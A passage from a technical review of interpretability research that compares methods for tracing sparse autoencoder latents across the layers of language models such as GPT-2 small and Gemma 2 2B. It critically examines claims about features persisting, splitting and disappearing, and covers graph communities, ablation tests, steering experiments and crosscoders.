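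A chain can also avoid drift. If the model carries one unchanging signal and each latent measures it with its own independent error, two latents ten layers apart correlate as strongly as two neighbours. For the panic chain, the five links from layer 0 to layer 5 guarantee a correlation of at least about 0.64 between the end latents, and the product of the links' correlations is 0.92. Computing the correlation between the end latents directly would show how much the chain drifts. Any study that reports long chains could include this check, since it involves one pair of latents rather than 600 million.

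### Communities

A chain follows one latent at a time, whereas a community can also contain branches and several related latents from the same layer. Balcells and colleagues looked for communities with two standard algorithms, Louvain and Leiden. Both can work by maximising modularity, which compares the weight of the edges inside communities with the weight that chance would put there. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives the standard formula as a sum over pairs of nodes. Grouping its terms by community turns it into

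$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2W}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of the edges in the graph, and $W_c$ is the weight of the edges inside community $c$. $K_c$ adds up the weights of the edges at each latent in the community, so an edge inside the community counts twice. The first term is the share of the total weight inside the community, and the second is the share expected by chance.

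Louvain starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes between communities as long as this raises $Q$. *Aligned at the Start* (2024) describes how Louvain then treats each community as a single node, sums the edge weights between communities, and repeats the process. Leiden, a later refinement, guarantees that the members of a community are well connected to one another.

In GPT-2 small, the simplest communities are often long chains with one latent per layer. One such chain, based on Jaccard similarity, has 11 latents about the programming language C++. Other communities branch from a general latent to specialised ones. A layer 2 latent for "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data leads to a layer 4 latent mainly for evidence in court. A layer 5 latent for "special" in several contexts leads to a layer 7 latent for "Special" in the job titles of law enforcement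 officials.

Both examples come from graphs based on necessity, which gives a high score to a broad latent followed by a narrow one but not to the reverse. A graph based on sufficiency would instead give high scores to narrow latents followed by broad ones. Showing that GPT-2's latents generally specialise would require counting both patterns under the same rule. Even then, the apparent specialisation could arise because the later dictionary split a feature that the earlier one kept whole.

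Modularity is also an awkward fit for layered graphs. Its chance term assumes that any two latents could share an edge, although here only neighbouring layers can. In a large graph, it can also join communities that have almost nothing to do with each other. Merging two communities raises $Q$ whenever the weight $w$ of the edges between them satisfies

$$w > \frac{K_1 K_2}{2W},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the values of $K_c$ for the two communities. Take two separate chains of 12 latents with links of 0.97, so that each value is about 21. A single stray edge of 0.1 is enough to merge them once the whole graph weighs more than about 2,300, which is the weight of just over 200 such chains. The graph of GPT-2 small is probably much heavier than that.

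This may explain a community covering both "Allen" and "Adams" as names, which Louvain found in the Pearson graph. The community has 24 latents, as many as two full chains through 12 layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that an algorithm designed for layered graphs might do better, for example one that penalises communities with many latents in the same layer.

Results also vary with the algorithm's random seed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ran Louvain ten times on a graph of 133 attention heads in GPT-2. Nine runs found five communities and one found six. The adjusted Rand index between the first run and the others averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. A graph with thousands of times as many nodes could behave differently, but a community that appears in only one run is weak evidence of structure in the model.

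### AND-like and OR-like patterns

Necessity and sufficiency can also show how several earlier latents relate to one later latent. If two earlier latents each have a necessity close to 1, both are active almost every time the later latent fires, which resembles a logical AND. If each has a sufficiency close to 1, the later latent fires almost every time either of them does, which resembles a logical OR.

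Balcells and colleagues looked for later latents with exactly two neighbours at 0.999 or above. Their best AND-like example is a layer 2 latent for mentions of Estonia. One of its layer 1 neighbours responds to places in the Baltic region. The other responds to place names, especially Estonia, and to people in legal matters. An OR-like example is a layer 1 latent for the term "Life". One of its layer 0 neighbours responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other responds to terms such as MetLife Stadium and Half-Life.

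The scores leave out half of what defines each gate. For an AND gate, the later latent must also fire whenever both inputs do. Suppose the Baltic latent and the place-name latent fire together on 300 tokens, and the Estonia latent fires on 100 of these and nowhere else. Both necessities are 1, but the Estonia latent does not fire on the other 200 tokens, where an AND gate would. For an OR gate, the later latent must not fire when neither input does. If the "Life" latent fired on 1,000 tokens and its two neighbours together fired on only 200 of them, both sufficiencies could still be 1. Counting how often all three latents fire together would reveal either problem.

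A pattern can pass this check without being a computation. The place-name latent may already represent Estonia, so that the layer 2 latent only continues it. The Baltic latent then has high necessity only because it is broader, and a latent for European places would have high necessity for the same reason. The "Life" pattern could also arise if the layer 0 dictionary splits a feature that the layer 1 dictionary represents with one latent. Stecher and colleagues give an example of nested firing without related meaning. They found seven other broad latents nested under a latent for sentence openers such as "Although" and "However", but only three were specialisations of it.

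Errors accumulate as the number of inputs grows. If each of $n$ earlier latents has a necessity of $1-\epsilon$, all of them are active on at least a fraction $1 - n\epsilon$ of the later latent's firings. At a necessity of 0.99, this lower bound is 98% for two inputs and 90% for ten. For ten inputs at 0.95, it is only 50%, though the actual share is about 60% if the misses are independent. This is why Balcells and colleagues restricted the search to two inputs and a very high threshold.

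Interventions give a stricter definition of a gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use two kinds on the components of a model. The first runs the model on the original text and replaces one component's activation with its value on an altered text. The second runs the altered text and restores one original activation. The two together distinguish an AND gate, an OR gate and a plain sum:

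| Relation | Replace one input on the original text | Restore one input on the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect disappears | No effect |
| OR | Little or no change | Effect returns |
| Sum | Effect weakens | Effect returns in part |

For the Estonia latents, the altered text might name Portugal instead. If the place-name latent alone activated the Estonia latent in that text, the pattern would not be an AND gate. Balcells and colleagues did not run this test, so their examples are best read as descriptions of when latents fire.

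### Graphs with attention and MLP latents

The GPT-2 graph contains only residual-stream latents, so it can show that a new latent appears at a layer but not which part of the layer wrote it. Laptev and colleagues add dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs. For a latent after layer $L$ with decoder direction $d$, they calculate three origin scores,

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d^{(P)}_k,$$

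where $P$ is $R$ for the residual stream before the layer, $M$ for the MLP output or $A$ for the attention output. Each score is the highest cosine with any latent in that dictionary. The combination suggests where the latent came from:

| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Processed: already present, then modified |
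| Low | At least one high | Newly created by the MLP or attention |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by the closest matches |

Repeating the search layer by layer builds a graph from one starting latent. The paper's main example starts from a layer 24 latent for particle physics. In the first layers, the latents' descriptions concern family relationships, survey data and study results. Particle physics first appears at layer 4, W and Z bosons at layer 11, gauge bosons at layer 17 and the Standard Model at layer 20.

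Laptev and colleagues interpret two steps as processing by the MLP. At layer 7, the latent has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its match in the previous layer. At layer 17, the cosines are 0.79 with an MLP latent about gauge theories and 0.48 with the match in the previous layer. These residual scores are so low that both latents could equally count as newly created. The boundary between "high" and "low" varies by layer, and they do not give it for this graph. In their steering experiments on adding a topic, they cut graphs wherever the residual score $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5. That rule would end this graph at layer 17 and exclude the latents about family relationships.

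The origin scores also assign each latent a single origin, but which of its matches are active varies from token to token. Among latents that fired on some token with only their attention match active, 45% fired on another token with their residual match active as well. Laptev and colleagues suspect that they did not train their own attention dictionaries for Gemma well enough, so the attention scores are probably too low. Attention matches were active much more often with Llama Scope, a set of existing dictionaries for a Llama model.

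### Removing latents to test the edges

An edge based on correlation or cosine may or may not correspond to an effect of one latent on the other. To find out, Balcells and colleagues removed earlier latents one at a time. They encoded the residual stream at layer $k$, set one latent to zero, decoded the result, and added back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. For a latent with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$, the vector passed on to the rest of the model is

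$$(\hat{x} - f d) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - f d,$$

so the intervention subtracts only that latent's contribution and adds no reconstruction error of its own. They then measured the average change in a latent at layer $k+1$ and took its absolute value. For each similarity measure, they divided the scores into ten ranges and tested ten random pairs per range at each of the 11 steps between layers.

The average effect increased with similarity for all four measures, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard. Part of the scatter could come from measuring the change in raw activation, because halving a large activation then counts for more than silencing a latent that only fires weakly. Balcells and colleagues conclude that their edges often indicate causal links but remain correlational.

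Redundancy can also hide a real link. If either of two earlier latents is enough to activate a later one, removing just one appears to have no effect because the other still activates it. This is the OR case in the table of interventions above. Removing both would reveal the links, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

Stecher and colleagues found that removing latents together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. In Pythia-160M, they removed 51 broad latents that had persisted through most of training, and the model's prediction loss rose by 0.90 nats. Removing 52 latents with similar firing rates but no narrower latents nested inside them had no measurable effect. When they removed latents one at a time, the two kinds looked equally important. The difference between the groups was smaller in Pythia-410M, where loss rose by 0.52 nats for the broad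 latents and 0.24 for the comparison group. These experiments test groups of latents rather than individual edges, but they show that removing a single latent can reveal little about its role.

In their own removal test on 13,106 active latents in Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues also compared latents with one active match to latents with several. Removing a match lowered the later latent's activation more if no other match was active. When a residual match and an MLP or attention match were both active, removing the residual match deactivated the other match about as often as it deactivated the later latent. In most of these cases, they had to remove every active match to deactivate the later latent. Even with every active match removed, the later latent was often about as likely to stay active as to deactivate, so the graphs must be missing some of its causes.

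To get stronger edges, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the latents at each layer to predict those at the next, working backwards from the model's output. They measure the link from latent $i$ to latent $j$ by the inner product of $i$'s decoder direction with $j$'s encoder weights, which estimates how much a unit of activation in $i$ raises the input to $j$. Across eight language models, the links were more concentrated on a few partners than those of seven other methods. They caution that this concentration partly follows from the training objective, and treat ablation and steering tests as the main evidence.

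Edges with a causal interpretation may still depend on the particular dictionaries used. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines graphs whose edges estimate the effect of one latent on another, using dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. It transfers the graphs between separately trained dictionaries and measures the share of the reference graph's squared norm that the transferred graph reproduces. One-to-one matching scored 0.221, and matching each latent to its nearest vector scored 0.246. Retraining the dictionaries with another seed may therefore change much of a graph.

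### Steering with a whole graph

If the latents in a graph belong together, changing all of them should affect the model's output more than changing the starting latents alone. Laptev and colleagues tested this first by suppressing a topic. They chose ten latents related to physics, most of them in layers 18 to 24, built a graph from each, and selected the latents in those graphs that were still related to physics. Gemma then continued a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for coherence and for how much it discussed scientific concepts.

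Removing latents that appear in the graphs gave a better combination of low topic scores and coherent text than removing only the ten starting latents. Removing them at every layer from 0 up to a chosen layer worked better than removing them at a single layer, and made the result less sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

Results were more mixed when the aim was to add a topic. Laptev and colleagues built graphs from layer 12 latents for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, then added multiples of the decoder directions along each graph. Steering at several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller experiment on research methods, steering worked best at layer 5, which had none of the starting latents but did have relevant ones identified through the graphs. The researchers had not properly tuned the settings for that experiment.

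These results show that the graphs can find useful latents, but are weaker evidence for the individual edges. The graph-based interventions changed more latents than the baseline, and the experimenters had filtered the latents by their descriptions. A useful control would steer with the same number of latents chosen by description alone, or apply the starting latent's own direction at every layer. The suppression test also used only one topic and one prompt.

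Graphs may also help explain side effects of steering. Earlier research found that strongly activating a layer 12 latent for London made Gemma write about fashion shows and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues built the latent's graph, found fashion-related latents in earlier layers, and inferred that the London latent inherited some of their meaning. However, they already knew about the fashion text when they built the graph, and a chain of nearest directions can drift from one topic to another. A more direct test would be to check whether the London latent fires on other text about fashion, and whether removing the earlier latents weakens it.

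## What persistence and disappearance across layers show

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passing through a layer if the next dictionary has at least one latent whose activations correlate with it at 0.95 or above, and as disappearing otherwise. A latent appears if the previous dictionary has no such match for it. In GPT-2 small, more than half of latents disappear and more than half appear at each layer, and both shares rise to about 80% late in the model. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

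Work on Gemma 2 gives a very different impression. In the SAE Match study, Balagansky and colleagues claim that certain features persist over several layers. Their main evidence is that matched latents had similar descriptions for about five layers. Laptev and colleagues cite this study for a broader claim, that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. GPT-4o mini scored each pair of descriptions as 1 (different), 2 (possibly the same) or 3 (the same), but the published curves show only average scores, not what share of latents persists. An average of 2 could mean that every pair scored 2, or that half scored 1 and half scored 3.

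Laptev and colleagues also traced where the active latents in Gemma 2 2B came from by checking which of their closest matches were active on the same token. Up to about layer 5, the origins were mixed and many latents had no active match. The pattern was fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16, more and more latents had an active match only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Dictionaries for a Llama model showed roughly the same three zones. Late layers in Gemma and Llama seem to carry more over from the previous layer, whereas in GPT-2 small the share of disappearing latents is highest late in the model.

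Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied a single test to both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They looked for a latent in the next dictionary with a decoder cosine of at least 0.3. Their results add a third pattern, in which the largest break comes right at the start:

| Study and model | What counts as a match | Early layers | Late layers |
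|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half unmatched | About 80% unmatched |
| Cho and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 86.8% unmatched from layer 0 to 1, then 16.0% | 30% to 40% unmatched |
| Cho and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 82.8% unmatched from layer 0 to 1, then 51.9% | Under 5% unmatched |
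| Laptev and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Closest latent by decoder cosine is active on the same token | Many with no active match | Most carried over |

### Why the studies disagree

A correlation threshold of 0.95 requires nearly identical activations, while a cosine threshold of 0.3 only requires two directions to be more alike than most. Balcells and colleagues plotted the number of matches at every threshold and found almost no passed-through latents at 1. The threshold had to be 0.2 or lower before a substantial number of latents had more than ten matches. The share of latents counted as disappearing can therefore take almost any value, depending on the threshold.

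Cho and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is three times the average similarity of random pairs. This is a weak safeguard because the test takes the best match among 16,384 or 24,576 candidates, and even if all of them are unrelated, the best will score well above an average pair. Some of the persistence in their late layers could come from chance matches.

Where the greatest losses appear also depends on the measure. The two GPT-2 studies used the same dictionaries, yet activation matching shows the greatest losses late in the model, while decoder matching shows them at the first step. One explanation is that the first layer moves information about each word to new directions without changing which words trigger the latents. The "panic" latents at layers 0 and 1, for instance, have a correlation of 0.97. Late in the model, directions may stay similar while firing patterns change enough to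 bring the correlation below 0.95.

Cho and colleagues attribute the early break to attention, which moves information between positions in the text, whereas layer 0 mostly encodes the identity of the current token. This explanation fits GPT-2 small, where the layer 0 dictionary describes the residual stream before any attention. It fits Gemma less well, because Gemma's layer 0 dictionary describes the output of the first layer, which already includes attention.

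SAE Match cannot record a disappearance, because it gives every latent a partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents have no proper one-to-one match. In one experiment, they moved only the better-matched latents to the next layer's dictionary and decoded the rest with the earlier layer's dictionary. Pairs with lower weight error reconstructed the next layer better. Balcells and colleagues let several latents share a partner, so in their study a latent can't disappear just because another latent has taken its best match.

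The studies also count latents differently. Balcells and colleagues count every latent once, while Laptev and colleagues count the latents active on sampled tokens, so a latent that fires often counts many times. Suppose a dictionary has 2,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens and persist, and 8,000 that each fire on 0.05% of tokens and disappear. Then 80% of its latents disappear, but an average token activates 20 of the persistent latents and only 4 of the others, so 83% of active latents persist. A similar pattern is plausible in real models, since latents that fire often also recur more reliably across random seeds.

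Differences between the models may explain some of the rest, but they are hard to separate from differences between the dictionaries. Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main directions of neighbouring decoders on a scale from 0 for unrelated subspaces to 1 for identical ones. After the first step, GPT-2 small scored above 0.9, while Gemma 2 2B averaged about 0.5 from layer 5 onwards. Yet individual latents had matches far more often in Gemma. The Gemma Scope dictionaries share a random seed, which could produce this combination by making individual latents at neighbouring layers similar even where the main directions differ.

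Dictionary sparsity also affects the matches. When Balagansky and colleagues replaced their early-layer dictionaries for Gemma with others that had more similar numbers of active latents, the matches explained noticeably more of the next layer's variance, even though the model was the same.

### Possible causes of a disappearance

When a latent has no match in the next layer, the model may have removed the feature. This can be tested without a second dictionary, because a vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose a latent has activation 4 and decoder direction $d$ on some tokens. If the next layer erases the feature, that layer's update $u$ should contain about −4 units along $d$ on those tokens, compared with similar tokens where the latent is inactive. If $d \cdot u$ is close to zero, the vector is still there.

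A feature that has moved to another direction would also look erased in this test. A researcher can check for this by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the next layer's activations, to predict when the old latent fires, then testing it on new text. If the probe succeeds, the information is still available, although the model may not use it.

Splitting, merging and absorption can leave a latent without a counterpart even if the information is intact. In a split, each narrower latent has a necessity near 1, and predicting the old latent from several new ones can confirm the split. When two latents merge, each old latent has a sufficiency near 1, because the merged latent fires wherever either of them did, and predicting the new latent from the old ones can confirm the merger. For absorption, the best tokens to check are those where the old latent fired but its nearest successor does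 not. If a more specific latent fires on most of them, it probably now fires in place of the general latent there.

Balcells and colleagues mention splitting and merging as possible explanations for disappearing latents but did not test for either, and they did not measure absorption. How much of the 50% to 80% these three processes account for is unknown.

The next dictionary may also lack a latent for a feature that is still in the residual stream. A dictionary has a limited width and never reconstructs its input perfectly, so the feature could end up in the reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues tested for this with the method described below.

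A latent may also lack a match in the next layer because of training noise, in which case another dictionary for that layer, trained from a different seed, might contain one. Training several such dictionaries and checking each for a match would test this. If only some of them contain a match, the model cannot be the reason the others don't.

Finally, the sample may contain too few firings. Suppose the latent at the next layer fires on 97% of the tokens where the first one fires, and nowhere else, with all activations at 0 or 1. The true correlation is about 0.985, well above the 0.95 threshold. But if the first latent fires only ten times in the sample, a single miss lowers the estimate to just under 0.95, so the pair fails about 26% of the time. With 1,000 firings, it would practically never fail. Repeating the calculation on more text, or reporting the disappearing share separately for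 rare and common latents, would show how much small samples affect the result.

### Looking for lost features in the reconstruction error

Balcells and colleagues tested whether the next dictionary had missed the features by examining the part of the residual stream that it fails to reconstruct. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and selected the cases where a latent reached at least 10% of its maximum activation. For each case, they reconstructed the next layer's residual stream vector $x$ with that layer's dictionary, computed the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, and measured its component along the earlier latent's decoder direction, $\varepsilon \cdot d$.

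If the feature were still present but missing from the dictionary, this value should rise with the old latent's activation. Balcells and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found no evidence of this. They concluded that the disappearing features no longer exist downstream, perhaps because they split or merged.

The conclusion goes further than the test allows. Suppose again that the old latent fires at 4, and ignore all other contributions along $d$. The possible outcomes are:

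| What happened to the feature | Amount along $d$ in the residual stream | Amount along $d$ in the error |
|---|---|---|
| The model removed it | 0 | 0 |
| It is still there, but the dictionary cannot represent it | 4 | 4 |
| It is still there, and other latents represent it | 4 | 0 |
| It moved to a direction at right angles | 0 | 0 |

The result is evidence against the second row but doesn't distinguish between the other three. In the third row, the model may not have changed the feature. Also measuring $x \cdot d$ would separate the third row from the first and last, and a linear probe could then separate the first from the last. In the last row, the feature could even be entirely missing from the new dictionary and leave no trace along the old direction.

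The test also used a different definition of disappearance, covering only latents whose necessity was below 0.4 for every latent in the next dictionary, rather than those whose best Pearson correlation was below 0.95. This excludes latents that split cleanly, because the old latent has a necessity of 1 for each narrower one. It also excludes a general latent that loses a few tokens through absorption, because the remaining general latent fires only where the old one did. Three equally frequent latents that never fire together would qualify if they merged, because each would have a necessity of 0.33 for the merged latent. The latents in the test are therefore probably a small and unusual part of the 50% to 80%, and splitting is unlikely to explain them.

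### Using seed mismatch as a baseline

Some latents would lack a counterpart even if the model did nothing between two layers, because separately trained dictionaries for the same layer don't fully match. The share of latents that disappear between layers should therefore be compared with the share that fail to match between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. The need for this baseline is an inference from the seed studies, and Balcells and colleagues did not report one.

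Let $D$ be the share of latents with no match at the next layer and $m$ the share with no match in another dictionary for the same layer. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a latent finds a match across layers only if it escapes both. The share lost because of a real change between layers is then

$$c = 1 - \frac{1-D}{1-m}.$$

Subtracting $m$ from $D$ would give a lower figure, because it would leave out latents that fail for both reasons. With made-up values for the seed mismatch, the correction looks like this:

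| Share unmatched across layers | Change between layers if 25% fail at one layer | Change between layers if 50% fail at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 73% | 60% |

If the baseline is high enough, the dictionaries alone could account for most of the early disappearances in GPT-2 small. A constant baseline could not explain the rise to 80%, but the baseline may vary by layer, so a researcher would have to measure it at each layer.

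The published seed figures can't serve as the baseline, because it must use the same measure and threshold. Leask and colleagues found that only 6% of latents lacked a match between dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but they required a decoder cosine of 0.7, not an activation correlation of 0.95. Bricken and colleagues used activation correlation and found a median best match of 0.72 between two one-layer models. More than half of those latents would count as disappeared under the 0.95 rule, but the two models also had different seeds, so that share overstates the effect of the dictionaries.

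The correction assumes that dictionaries at different layers have independent seeds. For Gemma Scope, a baseline from separate seeds would probably be too high, because the shared seed may already have removed some of the mismatch between layers. The two kinds of failure may also be related. If rare latents are more likely to fail both tests, the formula will underestimate $c$.

### Possible causes of persistence

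A high correlation between latents at neighbouring layers may only mean that the earlier layer wrote a vector to the residual stream and the next layer left it unchanged. If so, the two decoder directions should be similar, removing the earlier latent's contribution should stop the later one from activating, and the next layer's update should contain almost nothing along the shared direction. Balcells and colleagues point out that such latents take up space in the second dictionary without adding new information.

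The next layer may instead compute the feature again. For example, an MLP that receives the identity of a word could write the same vector that an earlier layer wrote. Removing the earlier latent would then have little effect on the later one, even though the two are highly correlated. The update test can distinguish this from copying, because a layer that computes the feature again should add something along the feature's direction.

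Some of Cho and colleagues' removal experiments show this kind of redundancy. They studied latents that fire on a single word and its variants, across six models. Removing these latents lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary set. But in the Llama Scope dictionaries, the word's rank among the predictions returned to within twice its original value in 96% to 98% of cases. Latents in Gemma Scope were harder to replace. Other latents at the same layer may also have carried the word, so the recovery does not show that a later layer computed it again.

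Two different features can also happen to fire on the same tokens. Suppose a sample contains "http" only in web addresses, where a colon always follows. An early latent that detects "http" and a late latent that predicts a colon could have a correlation of 1 if the late one fires only on "http". A chain linking them would seem to show one feature persisting, although the first latent detects the current token and the second predicts the next. Adding text in which "http" appears without a colon could separate them, as could comparing their effects on the model's output.

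Latents for single words are especially likely to produce such chains, because every layer can access the current token's identity. Their role can change with depth even if the word stays the same. Cho and colleagues found that removing them in early layers mainly disrupted later layers, while removing them in late layers changed the output directly.

### How long features last in crosscoders

A dictionary trained on several layers at once avoids matching, so it offers another way to study persistence. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer but only one activation per latent. For residual stream vectors $x^{(\ell)}$,

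$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}.$$

The encoders' outputs are added together to give one list of activations, and each decoder uses that list to reconstruct its own layer. Latent $i$ has a decoder vector $d_i^{(\ell)}$ at every layer, and these vectors can differ in both length and direction. The sparsity penalty for one token is

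$$\sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \big\| d_i^{(\ell)} \big\|,$$

so a latent pays for every layer it writes to. A long decoder vector suggests that the latent is useful for describing that layer.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked at one layer and faded in both directions, often gradually, but many still had substantial lengths across most or all of the model. These preliminary results suggest much longer lifetimes than the GPT-2 figures do.

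Part of the difference comes from what each method allows to change across layers. A crosscoder latent has the same activation at every layer, so a feature that weakens across layers can remain a single latent whose decoder vectors get shorter. With separate dictionaries, the latents that track this feature could have different firing patterns, and their correlation could fall below 0.95. This shared activation also prevents the crosscoder from showing a latent gradually becoming more specialised.

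In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, improved fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to the whole model. This suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they last. If most lasted for about five layers, we would expect the improvement to slow at around that width.

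The decoder directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted considerably, even at layers where the vectors remained long. To study the MLP's role in this drift, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Some latents were present only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. The shared latents' directions before and after the MLP were only weakly similar on average. MLPs appear to pass many features along without much change but write them in a different direction. This is evidence against simple copying, and it means that matching latents by decoder direction can miss features that persist.

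Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether decoder lengths are good evidence that a latent spans many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. To find out which layers a latent depends on, they set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the average relative change in the latent's activation, $S^{(\ell)}$. They then calculated

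$$\text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S^{(\ell)}}{\max_{\ell} S^{(\ell)}}.$$

Functional coherence is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. For example, changes of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 at four layers and zero at the others give 2. Applying the same formula to the decoder lengths gives norm coherence. In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence was only about 2.

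This gap does not show that features last for only two layers, because the crosscoder can read a signal present at eight layers from just two of them and still reconstruct it at all eight. A long decoder vector at a layer doesn't prove that the feature persists there either. The layer may contain something different that occurs on the same tokens, and the crosscoder can predict it equally well from the shared activation.

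Demou and colleagues also developed a version that draws each latent's weights at different layers from a common set of patterns. During training, it hides 5% of the layer inputs at random, which makes latents less likely to rely on a single layer. Functional coherence roughly doubled. In Gemma 2 2B, the latents that depended on the most layers included ones for US states and cities and for supernatural beings, while those that relied on a single layer detected digits or closing braces. How many layers a latent spans therefore depends on how the dictionary was trained, even for the same model.

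*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses a stricter form of sharing. It trains one ordinary autoencoder on vectors from every layer, so each latent has the same encoder and decoder weights throughout the model. A latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, contrary to the expectation that latents would switch on at some layer and stay on. The layer could also differ from token to token. Latents were active at more layers in larger models.

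These latents could turn off so soon because a feature that changes direction between layers may no longer activate the same latent. But the result stayed much the same after linear maps trained for each layer corrected for differences between the layers' coordinates. Such maps correct for changes that affect the whole residual stream, though they may still miss changes in the direction of individual features.

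*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of shared dictionary. A small router selects one layer for each token and passes that layer's vector to a shared autoencoder. Because the autoencoder sees only one layer per token, the method gives no direct evidence of how many layers a latent stays active for. However, the paper's examples from an ordinary autoencoder for Pythia-160M show gradual changes in strength. A latent for visual media was strongest in the early layers and faded with depth, while one for expressions of time grew stronger.

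### Training latents to have successors

Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train the latents to predict those at the next. Their method, sparse-to-sparse learning, has two phases. In the first, each layer's encoder activates 64 latents and its decoder predicts the residual stream at the following layer. The second phase works backwards from the model's output with only 32 active latents. The decoder's prediction goes through the next layer's encoder, which stays fixed, and training reduces the difference between the predicted latents $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$ and the actual ones:

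$$\big\| \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \big\|^2.$$

Two measures show how well the layers correspond. The first is the share of a latent's total link strength that goes to its five strongest partners. The second, $R^2$, is the share of variance in the next layer's encoder values that a linear map can predict from the current layer's values. The first comes from the weights alone, and the second uses encoder values from before the TopK step, so neither tests whether latents fire on the same tokens. For GPT-2 Large, the results were:

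| Method | Share of link strength in top five | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.231 | 0.313 |
| One encoder shared by all layers | 0.207 | 0.286 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 |
| Sparse-to-sparse, second phase without the sparse target | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 |

The shared encoder gives latent 512 the same encoder weights at every layer, so the numbering is consistent by design. Yet the shared encoder scored lowest on both measures in all eight models that Kaneko and colleagues tested. They suggest that a single encoder has to compromise between layers with different requirements. The drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed is consistent with this, because fixed encoder weights may detect one feature at layer 5 and a different mixture at layer 15. The shared encoder also preserved the models' outputs worst, so its low scores may be partly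 due to its being a poor dictionary.

To estimate how much correspondence comes from the residual stream changing slowly, Kaneko and colleagues in one control used the current layer's vector, unchanged, as the prediction for the next layer. This gave an average $R^2$ of 0.323 across the eight models, compared with 0.587 for sparse-to-sparse learning. The separate autoencoders average about 0.31, so on this measure they show no more correspondence than the slow change of the residual stream provides.

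Another control learned a map from one layer's latents to the next layer's without going through the residual stream. Its links were even more concentrated, with 0.766 of their strength in the top five, but its $R^2$ was only 0.309. Strong links between individual latents can therefore appear in the weights without much agreement in activations.

Kaneko and colleagues also followed latents through GPT-2 Large by choosing the strongest link at each step. A latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Another latent, for speech, split into one for content and one for attribution. Elsewhere, latents for attribution merged. A latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor, as its strongest partner's share of its link strength fell from 0.17 to 0.07. All but perhaps the first of these would fail a strict one-to-one test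 at some point.

In a small test, one language model described the latents and another judged whether linked pairs represented the same concept. The share judged to match was 72% for 50 sparse-to-sparse pairs, 48% for autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% for random pairs.

Since the language models stayed the same, the weaker correspondence between separate autoencoders must come partly from how the autoencoders were trained. This supports treating some disappearances as failures of the dictionaries. But sparse-to-sparse learning can't show how long features naturally last, because it rewards latents for having successors. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may suppress latents that contribute little to predicting the next layer. These could include latents for features that the model uses only briefly.

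## Following latents across training checkpoints

Between training checkpoints, the model changes as well as the dictionary, but both checkpoints can be run on the same text. If the layers that write a feature and the layers that read it change together, the feature's direction can rotate while the feature still activates on the same tokens. Activation matching would still link the two latents, whereas decoder matching could miss them.

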